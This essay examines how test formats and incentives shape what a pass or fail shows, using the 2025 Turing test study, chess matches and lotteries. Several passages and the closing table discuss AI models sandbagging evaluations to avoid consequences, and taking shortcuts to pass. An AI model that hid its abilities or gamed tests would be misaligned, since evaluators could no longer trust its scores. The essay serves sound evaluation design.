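In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people can't reliably tell it from a human in conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a version in which an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 1,023 games.

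Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, a detailed character to play. The fourth program, ELIZA, is a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Program | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
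| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with and without the persona, but the persona doubled its success. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. When they cited a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign that the witness was human, they were right more often than with most other reasons. The Turing test therefore rewards a machine for hiding what it knows, which would count as sandbagging in most other tests. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a program is rather than measuring intelligence directly.

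Playing such a character well is still an ability, and the pass is good evidence of it. To win, GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person in the same game, and it did so in both groups. Jones and Bergen reject the idea that whoever wrote the persona deserves the credit, since developers could train a model to behave that way without instructions.

#### When a tie is a pass

Under the usual criterion, a machine passes if its success rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, so a test that is too small to detect a difference makes passing easier. If Jones and Bergen had run only ten games with ELIZA, it would probably have passed. Two wins out of ten are not quite significantly below half, and a program with a true success rate of 23 per cent gets at least two wins 71 per cent of the time.

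Careless interrogators have a similar effect. If half of them guessed at random, a program that fools 23 per cent of attentive people would score about 37 per cent. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check for this, and its low score shows that enough people were paying attention. Requiring a success rate significantly above 50 per cent avoids the problem, because neither small samples nor random guessing helps a machine reach that reliably. GPT-4.5 met this stricter criterion in both groups.

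#### People with little reason to try

The paid participants in the Turing test received $13.75 for a session of about 50 minutes. Jones and Bergen leave open whether incentives would make interrogators more accurate. The same question applies to the human witnesses, who competed against the programs to seem human. A witness who gives dull one-word answers makes the program's task easier.

Any comparison with human performance has this problem if the people have little reason to try. Suppose people who try get 80 per cent on a test with two possible answers per question. If 30 per cent of participants click through it at random, the human average falls to 71 per cent, and a model that scores 75 appears to beat people. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee effort. The professionals who dropped out of the DeepStack poker match had lost about as much as they would have by folding every hand.

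### A test for formats

Whether a format measures ability depends on how well contestants can do once they have adapted to it. Let *B* be the best chance of passing that a contestant can reach with any style of play available to her. Two ratios then describe the format:

- evidence from a pass = *B*(strong) / *B*(weak)
- evidence from a fail = (1 − *B*(weak)) / (1 − *B*(strong))

If *B* rises steeply with ability, both ratios are high and the format still works for contestants who care only about passing. Suppose one player wins 60 per cent of games against a program, another wins 40 per cent, and both can force a draw at will. A pass has a ratio of only 1.5 in the queen-for-knight challenge, compared with about 25 in the sequential test, where forced draws don't help.

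Shortcuts count as a style of play if nobody prevents them, and they flatten the curve by raising a weak contestant's best chance of passing. A contestant who wants to fail poses a different problem for the organiser. Anyone can reduce their own chance of passing to zero, so no pass mark can measure her skill until the organiser gives her a reason to try.

### Paying for points

Paying contestants in proportion to their scores removes the pass mark, but their attitudes to risk still affect the result, as the card-guessing experiment by Brookins and colleagues shows.

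Students on the flat rate could expect about 8.3 points ($12.40) if they turned over five cards before each guess, or about 6.7 points ($10) with almost no risk if they turned over all 15. Brookins and colleagues calculate that a student who doesn't mind risk should choose five cards and a very cautious one should choose 15. Two equally skilled students could therefore differ by about a fifth in their average scores.

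The small difference in pay also gives players little reason to work out the best strategy, since a student who plays badly loses only a couple of dollars. Any larger reward from outside can outweigh the organiser's payments. If a sponsor has promised a player a bonus for beating a famous program, she again has a pass mark to aim for.

#### Paying in chances

An organiser can remove the effect of risk attitudes by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Suppose each student in the card game starts with a 40 per cent chance of a prize, and every point adds two percentage points. Turning over five cards gives her a 57 per cent chance on average, and turning over 15 gives 53 per cent. She wins either the prize or nothing, so cautious and bold students should both choose five cards. Witkowski and colleagues note that their lotteries for forecasters also have this advantage.

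When entrants compete for one prize, giving each a chance of winning equal to her share of all the points rewards caution. Suppose a rival has 50 points. A player who also scores 50 has a 50 per cent chance of the prize. If she instead gambles on an equal chance of 0 or 100 points, her expected score is the same, but her chance of the prize becomes either zero or 67 per cent, which averages 33 per cent. The ELF lottery avoids this by changing an entrant's chance of winning by a fixed amount per point.

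Lotteries are vulnerable to people who enter more than once. If ten equally good entrants compete and one of them submits five entries under different names, her chance of winning the prize rises from 10 to 36 per cent. Organisers therefore need to check identities. They also need entrants to work for a small improvement in their chances, which is a lot to expect when people can enter without much effort and still might win.

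### Raising the difficulty until the contestant fails

High-jump officials keep raising the bar instead of setting a fixed pass mark, and an athlete's result is the greatest height she clears. The same method works for puzzles, programming tasks and handicaps. The hardest level passed gives a lower limit on the contestant's ability, and the level failed gives an upper limit if the contestant was trying.

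Allowing several attempts at each level makes the lower limit less reliable. Suppose a weak contestant clears a level 30 per cent of the time and a strong one 80 per cent. If one success in three attempts is enough, the weak contestant passes 66 per cent of the time and the strong one 99 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. If two successes in three are needed, the figures are 22 and 90 per cent, a ratio of about 4.

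A contestant who wants to look weak can stop at any level she likes, but the pattern of her results may reveal this. Someone near her true limit usually fails gradually, perhaps clearing 90 per cent of tasks at one level, 60 per cent at the next and 20 per cent at the one after. A drop from 90 per cent to zero at the level where unwelcome consequences begin is suspicious. But a careful contestant could copy the gradual decline of a weaker one, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that she tried her best.

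Paying contestants for each level gives them a reason to continue. This doesn't help if they expect to gain more later by scoring low now, for example by getting a bigger handicap in next year's match. The organiser can remove that incentive by setting next year's handicap in advance.

### Opponents who want the opposite

An opponent who loses whatever the contestant gains will look for her weaknesses and close any loopholes she could use. A draw in an Armageddon game, where a draw counts as a win for Black, is therefore better evidence of skill than David Levy's quick draw with Svetozar Gligoric.

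The Turing test sets the human witness against the program, but a witness who is paid a flat fee has little stake in winning. An organiser could pay a bonus to both the interrogator and the human witness when the interrogator correctly identifies the human. The two would then be on the same side and might agree on a password beforehand, though Jones and Bergen's random pairing makes that difficult.

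The same idea can help with a model that may be hiding its ability. The organiser can pay a team of engineers according to the highest score they can get from the model by legitimate means, which gives them a reason to uncover any ability it may be hiding. They would also be tempted to use shortcuts or train the model on the test questions, so the final score should come from tasks they haven't seen.

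### Preset length and several pass marks

In a match of preset length, a contestant can still protect a lead or stop trying once the result is settled. Organisers can reduce this by paying for each game as well as for the match. Shin Jin-seo's sponsors did so, although his bonus for winning at least twice left him some reason to let the match score affect how he played.

Setting several pass marks instead of one makes gambling less attractive. The earlier contestant averages 45 points and can choose a cautious style with a spread of 5 or a wild one with a spread of 20. If the organiser pays the same amount for reaching each mark at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, she reaches 2.0 marks on average with the cautious style and 2.1 with the wild one. The wild style therefore increases her pay by about 5 per cent, whereas with a single mark at 50 it made her 2.5 times as likely to pass.

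This works only if the payments are about equal. If the organiser pays ten times as much for 70 points as for the other marks, contestants have reason to aim mainly for 70, and wild play becomes attractive again. Contestants may also coast between marks, since a player on 61 gains nothing by reaching 65.

An organiser with only one prize can draw the pass mark at random after the contest. If every mark from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a player who scores 61 has a 61 per cent chance of passing. Each extra point raises her chance by one percentage point, so she has a reason to keep scoring rather than aim for a particular mark. This is a form of score lottery, but unlike in a shared lottery, her chance doesn't depend on what other entrants do. The organiser has to make the draw publicly, because anyone who controls it can decide who passes.

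### Formats compared

The repairs in the last column assume that the organiser can check whether contestants followed the intended route.

| Format | Risk it invites | What a pass shows | What a fail shows | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a short match | Bold play until ahead, then safe play | Weak evidence of strength | Weak evidence of weakness | A longer preset match with pay for every game |
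| Avoid defeat | Blocked positions and early draws | She can hold this opponent with this method | She couldn't hold it even when playing safe | An opponent for whom a draw is a loss |
| Win with a head start | Calm play with a large head start, complications with a small one | The head start was enough at these settings and time limits | It may have been too small, or she may want a larger one next time | Future handicaps fixed in advance and published engine settings |
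| Open challenge for a prize | Many attempts and a search for one flaw | Somebody found a way to win | Little, unless many capable people tried | One declared attempt or a sequential test, with every game published |
| Pay per point of margin | Only what suits the player's own attitude to risk | Strength against this opponent, once luck has evened out | The same, if the pay is worth an effort | More games and a luck adjustment fixed beforehand |
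| Ranking with one prize | Extreme results | A good entry or a lucky gamble | Very little, since steady strong entrants often miss first place | A long league with more equal prizes |
| Forecasts ranked for a prize | Exaggerated probabilities | Accuracy or a lucky exaggeration | Little about an honest forecaster | Pay or chances in proportion to a proper scoring rule |
| Turing test | Hiding knowledge behind an ordinary character | It can seem human to these people for this long | Something gave it away, perhaps only its style | Bonuses for the people and a success rate clearly above half |
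| Rising difficulty | Stopping early, or repeated tries at one level | Ability at least at the hardest level passed | A limit, if the contestant was trying | Pay for each level and more than one success required |
| AI test with consequences above a mark | Sandbagging if the model wants to avoid them, shortcuts if it wants to pass | It can do the task, if the transcript shows the intended route | Almost nothing without evidence that it tried | A team paid for the model's best legitimate score on new tasks |
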